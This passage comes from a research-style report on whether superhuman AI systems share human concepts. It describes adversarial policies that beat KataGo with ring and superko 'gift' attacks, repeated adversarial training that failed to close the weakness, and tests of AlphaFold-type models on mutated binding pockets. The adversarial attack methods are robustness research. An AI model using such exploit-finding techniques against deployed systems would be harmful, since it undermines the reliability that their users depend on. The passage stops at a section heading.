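Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat the adversary by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other. The researchers also put the adversary on the online server KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. Its search was at a slight disadvantage against humans because it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. But the researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary also did badly against some other versions of KataGo.

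This makes Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength, useless here. A score of 97.3 percent would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, and so more than 1,000 above the best human. But the adversary wins by exploiting one weakness, so its score is almost no evidence of its skill at Go.

People can exploit the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and used its strategy without help from a computer. *Human games*, a page on the team's website, reports that he won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available there. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move.

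Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a nine-stone handicap, meaning the program placed nine stones before the game began. A top professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent, human or machine, but Pelrine still won. At one point his encirclement had several gaps, and the program could easily have saved its stones or captured some of his.

Pelrine is weak only compared with the program. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the result on the forum LessWrong, puts him at about amateur 6 dan, which it compares to an international master in chess. It advises other strong amateurs to build a small group that can barely survive inside the program's territory, let the program surround it, lightly surround the program's surrounding stones, and then fill their liberties. The program often responds with the relaxed moves it makes when far ahead.

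That recipe uses only ordinary Go concepts. Unlike the chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles, people could understand the weakness without learning an unfamiliar idea from the machine, but they needed an adversarial program to find it. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Experts can use a program for years without noticing that one of its concepts is only approximate if the positions where it fails rarely come up.

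### Other programs make the same mistake

The adversary also won some games against programs it had never played before. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5 percent), with both programs set to a superhuman level. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves, while its opponents kept making different ones.

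Pelrine's win against Leela Zero suggests that the low scores came more from a poorly aimed attack than from a sound defence. In a shorter series at 4,096 visits, he beat Leela Zero in six of nine games. David Wu, who created KataGo, tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with rings and found that all three badly misjudged them. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese program.

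These programs all learned mainly by self-play, but *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Tai-Lin Wu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar weakness in a network that had learned from a million games between strong human players. This suggests that self-play is not the cause. Like KataGo's network, this one was made of convolutional layers, which combine information only from neighbouring points. In 24 of the adversary's games, the network's measured probability of falling for the attack was 70.4 percent.

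Ju and colleagues then replaced three of the network's ten blocks with transformer blocks, which let every point use information directly from any other point. The probability fell to 23.9 percent, and the average squared error in recognising rings fell from 2.58 to 1.07. So the mistake can occur without self-play, and difficulty combining information from distant parts of the board probably contributes to it. But that can't be the only cause, because *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a program built on a transformer alone was still vulnerable.

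### How a network could miscount a ring's liberties

Wu suggested an explanation in comments under the LessWrong essay. Each convolutional layer in KataGo's network updates its numbers for a point using only the three-by-three square around that point. The network has to pass information from further away between neighbouring points, layer by layer, to combine it, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

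A simple way to count liberties under this restriction is for each stone to pass a running total along the group. For example, a stone that receives a count of three from the east and has one liberty of its own to the north passes a total of four to its western neighbour. Other totals travel in the opposite direction. This method counts correctly for a straight line of stones or a group that branches like a tree, because no total passes through the same stone twice.

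In a circular group, the messages return to where they started, so the program will count the same liberties again unless the messages record which ones it has already counted.

As an invented example, take 16 black stones around the border of a five-by-five square. White stones occupy every neighbouring point except four, one outside the middle of each side, so the ring has four liberties. A stone in one corner has no liberties of its own, so its estimate is the sum of the two messages reaching it, one from each direction. Every message moves one stone per step.

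For comparison, the last column shows the same stones after White has replaced the black stone in the opposite corner. That stone had no liberties either, so the remaining chain of 15 stones still has four liberties.

| Steps | Estimate in the closed ring | Estimate in the open chain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 (one lap) | 8 | 4 |
| 32 (two laps) | 16 | 4 |

After one lap, each message carries a count of all four liberties, so the corner stone adds four and four to get eight. After two laps, it gets 16. In the open chain, the messages reach the ends and the estimate stays at four. For a ring of n stones with L liberties, the estimate after T steps is 2·L·T/n when T is a whole number of laps. The estimate for the ring is correct after eight steps, but a network cannot always stop there because larger groups need more steps.

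The network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 80 of these convolutional layers, two in each of its 40 blocks. That is enough for a message to travel around this small ring five times, or around a ring of 40 stones twice. An inflated count would lead the network to rate the ring as certain to win any race to capture, so it would be unlikely to play a move to save it.

In a later comment, Wu described two concepts a network could learn. One is the size of the set of empty points next to a group, which is what the rules mean by liberties. The other is a sum that starts at one stone and moves from neighbour to neighbour, adding liberties, without turning straight back. The first is more elegant mathematically, but the second is easier to compute because it needs less memory. The two agree on most groups in normal games, so the training data does little to steer a network towards the first.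 Programmers make a similar mistake when they write code to explore a road map and forget to mark the places already visited.

This is a hypothesis. Wu said he was more than 70 percent confident that it captures the main reason for the error, even if the details are wrong, but that he had no explicit confirmation. Nobody has found this running total in KataGo's activations, and the numbers in the table are only illustrative.

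### Evidence for and against the explanation

The best evidence is that cutting the ring removes the error. Wu edited positions that KataGo had misjudged so that the surrounding stones no longer connected in a ring, while the group inside remained surrounded. KataGo then judged them correctly. The result was the same whether the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the group inside. This also answers the LessWrong essay's objection that KataGo can solve ordinary problems with liberties inside a group, since those problems don't involve a large ring.

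The rarity of large rings whose safety is in doubt would explain why training did not correct the error. Wu estimates that they occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. Among top professionals, he says, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common, and a network needs only a few layers to recognise them. It would therefore learn to handle small rings separately and gain almost nothing from a more complicated method for large ones.

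Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the error inside the network. They took positions with a ring and broke it with as small a change as possible, such as swapping the colour of one stone. The liberties, the best moves and the fate of every group stayed the same, and the score changed by at most one point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

They then compared the activations on each pair. Each layer of this network has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed across the entire board. The difference was smaller when the ring was safe anyway, and it disappeared in a control position where the ring was already broken and the swapped stone was irrelevant. The same channels also changed after KataGo trained on positions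 with rings.

In the few positions tested, these channels at layer 26 clearly respond to whether a ring is closed, but the error may begin in an earlier layer. When Wang and colleagues compared KataGo before and after its training on rings, the two networks began to differ at around layer 16, and differed more sharply at layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues also did not alter the layer 26 channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation changed. An inflated liberty count or some other mistake about rings could produce this kind of difference.

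KataGo's design narrows the hypothesis. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Wu's paper on the program, the network's input marks the stones in groups with exactly one, two or three liberties, so the network doesn't have to count those. So either the miscounting affects groups with four or more liberties, or the messages add up something broader, such as how safe the group looks. Miscounting only groups with four or more liberties would still be enough to lose games. In one of Pelrine's wins, the ring could no longer escape although it still had several liberties, and the capture took nearly 40 more moves.

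In the versions of KataGo described in that paper, two or three of the network's blocks also compute averages and maximums over the whole board, so the network isn't purely local. This helps with questions such as who is ahead, but an average doesn't show which liberties a message already includes.

In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu instead emphasized that people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake, and gave an example involving eyes. An eye is false if the opponent can eventually force the player to fill it in. Players often judge an eye by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls at least two, the eye is probably false.

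That rule fails for some groups that form a loop. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, both eyes look false but work as real ones, because the stones around each eye also connect through the rest of the loop. People also get this wrong at first, though Wu says they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

Miscounted liberties and misjudged eyes could both contribute. In each case, a rule that uses local information works for nearly every group but fails when the group loops back on itself. Researchers could partly separate the two explanations by building rings of different lengths with the same number of liberties. If the program miscounts liberties because messages keep circulating around the ring, it should overestimate them more in short rings than in long ones, because the messages go around more times. There is no reason to expect that pattern if the program is misjudging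 eyes.

There is also evidence that KataGo has difficulty with groups that are not rings. Partway through its training, the adversary won by capturing large groups, most of them not rings, that had few liberties left. It first surrounded them with many single stones that KataGo could have taken. This earlier attack won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, probably because the capture was only a move or two away and the search could find it. The ring attack may stand out partly because it still works when KataGo searches.

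### What KataGo has in place of "safe"

KataGo has an approximate concept of a group's safety. Its judgement agrees with the rules for nearly all the groups that occur in normal games but is badly wrong for many large rings. It gives such a ring a high chance of survival, and the opponent then captures it. KataGo's error is about whether the group is safe, not how important safety is compared with territory or influence, so this can't be a reweighted concept.

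This failure doesn't show that KataGo lacks a concept of a group. KataGo connects its stones, attacks and defends ordinary groups, and judges almost the same position correctly once the ring is cut. The attack depends on some of this skill, since KataGo has to connect its stones to complete the ring. A program that treated every stone separately would be much easier to beat and would not fail in such a specific way.

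The failure also doesn't show that KataGo's concept of safety became strange because the program surpassed people. The network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games made a similar mistake, and KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional, lost every game. A much earlier version of KataGo did better against the finished adversary, but apparently not because it understood rings. The team's expert thought it made more defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of those moves happened to save the ring.

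How much KataGo's concept differs from the human one remains uncertain. If rings are an isolated exception, training on enough examples should fix the problem and give the program the ordinary concept for practical purposes. KataGo's developers have tried this, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* that new ring attacks still worked. Their results also bear on the dispute over whether the failure counts against the natural abstraction hypothesis.

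## Attempts to repair the Go programs, and what the failure says about concepts

Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo's ring error was only a gap in its experience, which training on more rings should close, or a flaw in the network's design, which a different design should avoid. They examined a version of KataGo that its developer had trained on ring positions, another copy that they put through nine rounds of attack and defence, and a new program that they built around a transformer. All three beat the original adversary in nearly every game, but they lost regularly to new adversaries trained against each of them.

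| Program attacked | Attack | Program's visits per move | Games won by the attacker | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
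| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The paper calls a program *human-robust* if it never loses a game that a person of ordinary skill could have saved by taking over at the right moments, without hindsight. None of the programs met this standard. Against most of the ring attacks, an amateur could capture the small group inside the ring before the ring ran out of liberties.

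### Training on hand-made rings

In December 2022, David Wu, KataGo's creator, set 0.08 percent of its self-play games to start from handmade positions based on the adversary's strategy. Go players online found other rings that caused trouble, and he added those too, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months, the network's evaluations of many ring positions had changed dramatically, and later versions defended well against the original adversary.

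The protection didn't extend to new adversaries. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further and won 47 percent of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The December 2023 network had received over twice as much ring training, but Tseng and colleagues' next adversary beat it 65 percent of the time. Wu added positions from that attack to the training too, but another adversary won 75 percent of games against the May 2024 network. That adversary still won 56 percent when the network used 65,536 visits, about a thousand times as many as the December network needs to surpass the best humans.

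The successful attacks differed in ways that hardly matter to a person. One relied on a particular crosscut shape in the group inside the ring, and another on a larger, oblong ring. KataGo seems to have learned to judge certain kinds of ring without learning a method that works for rings in general.

Wu explains that ring positions come in so many kinds because several of their features can vary. A ring can be big or small, with a large eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and each group involved has its own number of liberties. Ordinary races to capture vary just as much, but self-play produces plenty of them, and what the network learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to rings.

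The training did help, as attackers won less often than the original attack's 97 percent, and Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, found one of the new attacks hard to copy. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the team's website, he failed more than 20 times before beating the December 2023 network with the crosscut attack at 512 visits. He succeeded only by disguising his last threat against the ring as a threat to capture something else. KataGo avoided a connection that would have doomed the ring at once, then failed to make the capture that would have saved it. It seems to have recognized the danger to the ring inconsistently rather than not at all. The larger ring was easier, and he won with it at 4,096 visits after two failures.

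### The gift attack

One adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues started its training from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack.

The attack centres on a small space beside a group of the adversary's stones that should be dead. KataGo already has one stone there and adds another, which gains nothing. The adversary captures both with a single stone. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return, but this would restore the exact board from before it added its second stone, and the *positional superko* rule forbids repeating an earlier board. The adversary therefore keeps the space, which can give its group the second eye it needs to live.

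This attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched more. Pelrine reproduced it only against KataGo without search. Wu points out that the disaster is just two or three moves away, so a modest search can usually find it.

He also found that the network's raw predictions in these positions did not vary with the superko rule. The same shape often arises harmlessly in normal games, where the moves come in a different order, and his best guess is that the network overgeneralises from those cases. The network receives an input marking the moves that superko currently forbids, but when KataGo offers the gift, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away.

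If Wu is right, KataGo has an approximate concept of when it can recapture, just as it has one of when a group is safe, and the ring error is less likely to be an isolated oddity. A little calculation corrects the recapture error, but even a great deal often fails to correct the ring error.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's official training used few ring positions, and people had chosen them by hand. To expose the program to more of them, Tseng and colleagues trained a copy of the 2022 network with 18 percent of its games against the current adversary and the rest against itself. Once the network's win rate levelled off, they trained the adversary to beat the improved network. They completed nine rounds of this process in all.

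At 256 visits, each new network soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the adversary it had trained to beat. It also beat the earlier adversaries, because their games were still in its training data. This avoided one plausible failure, in which the network forgets one defence as it learns the next.

However, the final adversary in the series won 59 percent of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. Another adversary, which had played no part in the nine rounds, won 81 percent at 512 visits after training with less than 5 percent of the network's training compute. It also attacked a ring, but a long one surrounded by many stones that KataGo could have captured on its next move. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, reports that this adversary's win rate fell to 4 percent at 4,096 visits, so the defence made at least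 some attacks much harder.

All nine adversaries in the series also used rings, with variations in size, location and the group inside. Tseng and colleagues judge that a person would find the variations about equally easy to handle, but each was partly a new problem for the network. After nine of them, what the network had learned was more like a growing list of dangerous shapes than the ordinary concept of a safe group.

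The training also made KataGo somewhat weaker at normal Go. When the original 2022 network and the hardened one both had 4,096 visits, the original won 66 percent of their games, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Learning a general concept of safety should not have made KataGo's normal play worse, though the decline may reflect the training time spent on strange games.

Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a full defence. Finding attacks was the bottleneck, because it took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. A good test would be to leave some kinds of ring out of training. If the network judged those correctly too, it would probably have learned something general.

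### A transformer in place of convolution

Wu explains the error by the way convolutional layers pass information between neighbouring points, which lets liberty counts keep circulating around a ring. The team had already tried convolutions that cover a wider area and saw no improvement, but that test was inconclusive because the networks learned from old KataGo games. For a clearer test, Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch on its own self-play.

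The program reached roughly the level of the strongest professionals at 32,768 visits. *Vision transformer*, the team's page about it, describes three games against professionals. The program beat Yilun Yang and split two games with Ryan Li. It lost the first game against Li after mistakes in a complicated corner opening that had troubled earlier programs.

The original adversary plays at a novice's level and had trained only against a convolutional network. Without further training, it still won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. A retrained version won 78 percent at 65,536 visits, and Pelrine also won with a ring. The transformer misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11.

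These results weaken any explanation that relies on convolution alone. They don't rule out miscounting, because a network that can use information from anywhere on the board must still work out which stones belong to the same group. A shortcut that ignores loops may be the easiest solution for a transformer as well. Tseng and colleagues also accept that a much deeper transformer might do better. They trained theirs for only 563 GPU-days, under 2 percent of what the December 2023 KataGo network had received, which is why the attacker's share of compute in the table is so high.

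Ju and colleagues got a more encouraging result with the mixed network described in the previous section. It resisted the original adversary better, and its accuracy at reading *ladders*, zigzag chases that can cross the whole board, rose from 59 to 80 percent. But their 720 test games against the adversary all started from positions in which the ring already existed, and they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. KataGo's ring training also looked successful until someone trained a new adversary against the updated program.

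Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only copies of itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side learns to punish the other's mistakes. Self-play can't be the whole explanation, because Ju and colleagues' networks learned from human games and also misjudged rings. Large rings in real danger almost never occur in either kind of training, and self-play may matter mainly because it does nothing to change that. Training against varied opponents, including some that look for weaknesses, would help to test this, and Tseng and colleagues suggest it as a possible remedy.

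### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has continued to improve. The log on its training site records more than 95 million training games and, in April 2026, a new large network that went into use for self-play. KataGo's release notes from May list experimental support for training transformers, and *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the project released a major transformer design that summer. The notice credits the new network with fewer misreadings in complicated fights but doesn't mention rings.

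In his interview with Go Magic, published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considered the underlying problem unsolved, because some combination of a large enough ring and unusual surroundings would continue to defeat the network. Nobody appears to have published a newly trained attack on the 2026 networks, so their resistance to one is unknown. The earlier repairs are a reason not to infer that resistance from how well the networks handle familiar rings.

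### The dispute over natural abstraction

Soon after the original attack became public, readers on the forum LessWrong argued about whether it counted against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that different learners converge on the same concepts. One commenter called it "a pretty big strike" against the hypothesis. On his reading, natural concepts act as attractors, so a learner that gets close to the concept of a tree should end up with that concept rather than something that is almost a tree. Go has very simple rules, and "liberty" is about as clear as a concept can be, yet KataGo apparently settled on a similar but different concept.

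Wu replied by pointing to the two ways of counting liberties described in the previous section. The rules count the set of distinct empty points, while a running total is easier to compute but gives the wrong count for rings. He argued that the two methods so rarely give different results in normal games that even a slight difference in how easy they are to compute could decide which one a network learns.

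Another commenter agreed that the failure weakens the hypothesis, but thought KataGo had almost learned the natural concept. He expected that methods for making networks more robust would bring them closer to it.

The later experiments tested that expectation, and their results somewhat favour the critics. In the nine-round experiment, nearly a fifth of the training games were against an opponent that specialised in rings, so rings were no longer rare. If scarce data had been the only obstacle, the network should have learned the true concept, but it improved mostly on the rings it had trained on. A defender can reply that the data were plentiful but not varied. Each adversary kept using one kind of ring once it had found one that worked, so a simpler concept with a few exceptions could still fit nearly all the training data. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis less useful,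 because people would have to know which rare cases separate the true concept from its simpler substitutes before they could rely on a network to learn it.

The failure counts much less against the theorem by Wentworth and Lorell, described in the first section, than against the broad claim that learners converge on whatever concepts seem simple to us. The theorem guarantees a match only for a concept that can be worked out from either of two separate observations. Suppose the two observations are the left and right halves of a Go board. Neither half is enough to count the liberties of a ring that crosses the middle, so the theorem doesn't cover that count. The failure also suggests that the theorem may leave out many concepts that people care about, because whether something is safe, legal or owned often depends on facts spread over a wide area.

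### A defect or a different ontology?

KataGo is trained to win, and misjudging a ring loses games, so it is debatable whether the error shows that KataGo uses different concepts from ours or just that it is bad at judging rings.

The case for calling the failure a defect is that KataGo differs from its human opponents only in what it predicts. Its search uses the same rules of capture. When the ring is about to be captured, its estimated chance of winning falls to roughly what a person would estimate, and in many positions a longer search leads it to the right move earlier. People with different concepts can agree on all the facts and still classify them differently, but here the difference disappears once the outcome is clear. On this view, KataGo's error is like that of a driver who misjudges distances in fog, which doesn't show that the driver has a different concept of distance.

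The best argument on the other side is that the network may correctly compute a quantity that researchers mistake for safety. Suppose a researcher finds activations in KataGo that track whether a group is safe in thousands of ordinary positions. If Wu is right, those activations track something else, such as a total that counts some liberties twice. A doomed ring does have plenty of liberties by that measure, so the network would have computed it correctly. This account fits the error, which is much more systematic than a driver's mistakes in fog would be. The error depends on whether the ring is closed, independently trained programs share it, and it keeps returning in new forms after training on examples.

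The error can be a defect, judged by what KataGo's training rewards, and also reflect a different ontology, in that the program's internal categories differ from ours. Under this report's definition, an approximate concept counts as ontology divergence even when it is also a mistake. But nobody has yet identified the substitute quantity in KataGo's activations, so the claim of a different ontology depends on a mechanism that is still a hypothesis. The error also doesn't support the idea of superior concepts beyond human reach, since a beginner can see what KataGo gets wrong.

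The label matters most for predicting whether further training will remove a mismatch. Each game KataGo loses to a ring provides a training signal for correcting the concept, and years of such corrections have reduced the error without eliminating it. The fruit-sorting machine that ships wax apples gets no such correction, because its records show complete success. If approximate concepts can survive training even when they make a program lose games, they should survive more easily when no failure is recorded.

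## What protein and genome models have learned about biology

A program that predicts protein shapes gets feedback only on structures that laboratories have measured, most of them natural proteins. If it uses a shortcut in place of a physical concept, and the shortcut works for natural proteins, training may never expose the difference. Researchers have therefore altered proteins to test whether the predictions change as they should according to physics. They have also searched inside protein and genome models for concepts that biologists already have and for new ones.

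### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called *residues*, that folds into a shape that largely determines its function. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in the CASP14 prediction contest in 2020, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from the order of its residues, usually with close to experimental accuracy. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. Researchers call such programs *co-folding models* because they predict the protein's shape and the other molecule's position together.

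AlphaFold is superhuman in a different sense from AlphaZero. No person could ever work out thousands of atomic positions by looking at a sequence, so the alternatives to AlphaFold were earlier programs and slow laboratory methods, not human experts. But people do have concepts that explain why proteins fold as they do. Atoms can't overlap, opposite charges attract, and a chain tends to settle into a shape with low *free energy*, the quantity that determines how much time a molecule spends in each shape.

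AlphaFold 2's most important input is a *multiple sequence alignment*, a table of related protein sequences from many species. When two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often favours a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across species are probably neighbours. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that AlphaFold 2 does not explicitly derive structures from a compact theory of folding.

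*Match and Correct* (Khire, Manikandan and colleagues, 2026) describes two broad views of what the network does with this input. The first is that it recognises a familiar type of fold from the evolutionary data and then makes small adjustments. The second is that it has learned something like the energy function that governs real folding. Both could be true, because a network could recognise the fold first and then use the energy function to refine it.

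### The case for a learned energy function

In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) made the early case for the second view. They proposed that AlphaFold 2 can judge how well a shape suits a sequence without evolutionary data, and needs the alignment only to find a good shape among the vast number of possibilities.

To test this, they took away the alignment and gave AlphaFold a sequence together with a *decoy*, a candidate structure that might be nearly right or badly wrong. They hid the decoy's own sequence and most of its side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another. They then scored each decoy as

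pLDDT × pTM × (similarity between the decoy and AlphaFold's output)

where the first two terms are AlphaFold's estimates of its own accuracy. The third is there because AlphaFold may change the decoy, and its confidence applies to the changed version.

The test used 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each, and compared the ranking with the decoys' true quality. DeepAccNet is a neural network built for this task, and Rosetta's energy function is a formula people designed from physics and known structures.

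| | AlphaFold | DeepAccNet | Rosetta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with true quality | 0.925 | 0.831 | 0.760 |
| Average quality of the top-ranked decoy (1 is perfect) | 0.933 | 0.917 | 0.901 |

AlphaFold could have seen many of these proteins in training, but simple recall is a poor explanation for its results. When it was given neither an alignment nor a decoy, its predictions for the same proteins scored only 0.408 on average, and a score above 0.5 generally means the overall fold is right. AlphaFold also outscored every method entered in CASP14's contest for judging structures. When Roney and Ovchinnikov searched for shapes that raised AlphaFold's confidence, they substantially improved its alignment-free predictions for 50 of 123 proteins.

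This is good evidence that AlphaFold can recognise a suitable shape without being given evolutionary data, but weaker evidence that it has learned physics. Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" for any function that is best near the natural structure and generally tracks how likely a shape is, and say they don't mean a literal free energy. Many functions fit that description but would give different results for a protein that evolution never produced.

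Khire and colleagues trained probes on each of the 48 layers of OpenFold, an open-source reproduction of AlphaFold 2, to read off the distance between every pair of residues in the final prediction. The r² of a linear probe rose from 0.50 at the start to 0.83 by layer 18, stayed nearly level until layer 33, and reached 0.93 at the end. Shapes rebuilt from these distances already had the right general fold by layer 9. This fits early recognition followed by refinement, but it doesn't show whether the refinement follows anything like energy.

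AlphaFold 2 clearly shares our concept of distance, but its designers put it there. They trained the network to output distances between residues and gave it components meant to keep those distances consistent, so that the distance from A to C never exceeds the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Finding distances inside AlphaFold 2 is therefore less informative than finding threats inside AlphaZero, because AlphaZero's designers never gave it the concept of a threat.

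### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Co-folding models do very well on standard tests. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5 percent of small molecules within two ångströms of their true position on one benchmark, and 93.2 percent when given the pocket where the molecule binds. (An ångström is roughly the width of a hydrogen atom.) AutoDock Vina, a conventional physics-based program, places about 60 percent that accurately when given the same information.

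In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on proteins they had altered so that the correct prediction should change. Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged residues help hold it in the protein's binding pocket.

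The researchers replaced the 11 residues that touch ATP in three ways. First they used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which has almost no side chain and so removes the original contacts. Then they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, so 11 of them should fill the pocket. Last, they swapped each residue for one with very different size and polarity, such as a small polar residue for a large oily one. They also simulated the forces between the atoms to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

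| Change to the pocket | ATP bound in simulation | Where the co-folding models put ATP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | In the pocket (all four) |
| All glycine | 42% | In the pocket (all four) |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | Fully in the pocket (two), or shifted but still drawn to it (two) |
| Dissimilar residues | 0% | In the pocket (all four) |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks because ATP still binds 42 percent of the time in the simulation, so it was reasonable for the models to leave it in the pocket. The predictions in the other two rows are much harder to defend, and several had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The simulation makes its own approximations, but it doesn't need to be very precise to rule out ATP binding in a pocket full of phenylalanine.

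All four models had CDK2 with ATP in their training data and might have been reproducing it. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a complex absent from the training data of all four, an inhibitor bound to the related protein MEK1. Three models kept the inhibitor almost exactly in place after every change, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom placed it incorrectly even before any changes.

They then made the same three kinds of change to 285 protein–molecule complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. For the complexes it had originally predicted correctly, it left the molecule in the same position more than half the time after each kind of change. Even among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 42 to 52 percent still had the molecule in its old position, compared with 78 percent when the pocket was intact.

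Masters and colleagues attribute this result to the evolutionary input. A handful of mutations barely affects a search for related proteins, so the model probably receives the same alignment and known structures as before. The models also have to put the molecule somewhere, and they were trained mainly on complexes in which it had bound. Researchers could measure how much the alignment matters by rerunning the test without it, or with the same mutations added to the related proteins. If the molecule then left the pocket, that would mean the network can predict the effect of the mutations but the alignment normally overrides that prediction.

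The models did respond to some changes in the molecule itself. Masters and colleagues attached methyl groups to glucose one at a time, blocking the hydrogen bonds that hold it in place, and simulated binding fell from 91 percent to 81, then 6, then zero. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of its pocket, while Boltz-1 was slow to move it. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, which the researchers count as the expected response, although the sugar was still bound most of the time at that point in their own simulation. When they replaced ATP's negative tail with positively charged groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 partly moved the molecule only after the third group, and the other two models hardly moved it.

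These models seem to have an approximate concept of binding, such as "proteins of this family hold such molecules here". It agrees with physics for natural proteins but fails when someone destroys the binding pocket, much as KataGo's concept of safety fails for rings of stones. Physics determines which answer is right, so the models' concept can't be just a reweighted version of ours. But the original pocket did not fully determine their predictions, and their responses to methyl groups and charge suggest that the concept includes some chemistry.

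### Physics and memory in a newer model

Boltz-2, which appeared in June 2025, has additions that might help. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), it can apply simple physical forces while it generates a structure, for example to push atoms apart. That should prevent overlaps, but it wouldn't by itself enable the network to recognize that a pocket no longer binds anything. A separate module, trained on 1.2 million measurements, predicts how tightly a molecule binds, and the ruined pockets would be a good test of it. However, *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) finds that Boltz-2 and AlphaFold 3 are about equally limited at predicting how much a mutation deforms a protein, especially when the mutation is disruptive.

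Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, measured how probable Boltz-2 makes each shape of a protein, including shapes too rare to turn up in ordinary sampling. This allows a direct comparison with free energy, because the energy gap between the folded and unfolded states of a real protein is

ΔF = kT · ln(p_folded / p_unfolded)

where kT is the typical energy of thermal motion. Chignolin, a tiny designed protein, is unfolded about 45 percent of the time in experiments, a gap of 0.2 kT. Boltz-2 gives a 0.0025 percent chance of leaving the folded state, which would be a gap of about 10.6 kT. It has the right favourite shape and a wildly exaggerated preference for it. A function like that could still rank decoys very well, which is why ranking alone can't establish that a model has learned energy.

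Other results look more like physics. The protein p38α has two pockets, and Boltz-2 put a molecule called 4-FPP in the main one 99.97 percent of the time. When Hasyim added a second molecule that also binds there, 4-FPP almost always moved to the other pocket. Both placements match experiments, but the experimental structures were in Boltz-2's training data.

MEK1 with the inhibitor that Masters and colleagues used is too old an example to count as unseen for Boltz-2. The model gave a 7.9 percent chance to a second position that no experiment supports, and a standard calculation of the forces found no stable position there either. Hasyim suspects that Boltz-2 picked up this position from other structures, since two thirds of the known MEK1 structures with ATP-like molecules have a similar chemical group at that spot. He concludes that Boltz-2 has learned some physics but has also memorised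 some of its training data.

Laboratory successes show that such models can do more than repeat their data. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, used its model ESMFold2 to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. Between 36 and 88 percent of the compact designs worked in the laboratory, and the successful ones had little similarity to known sequences. These results are compatible with the failures on ruined pockets, because a design search looks for proteins that the model rates highly, so it mostly tests the model where its concept of binding works best.

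### Features in protein language models

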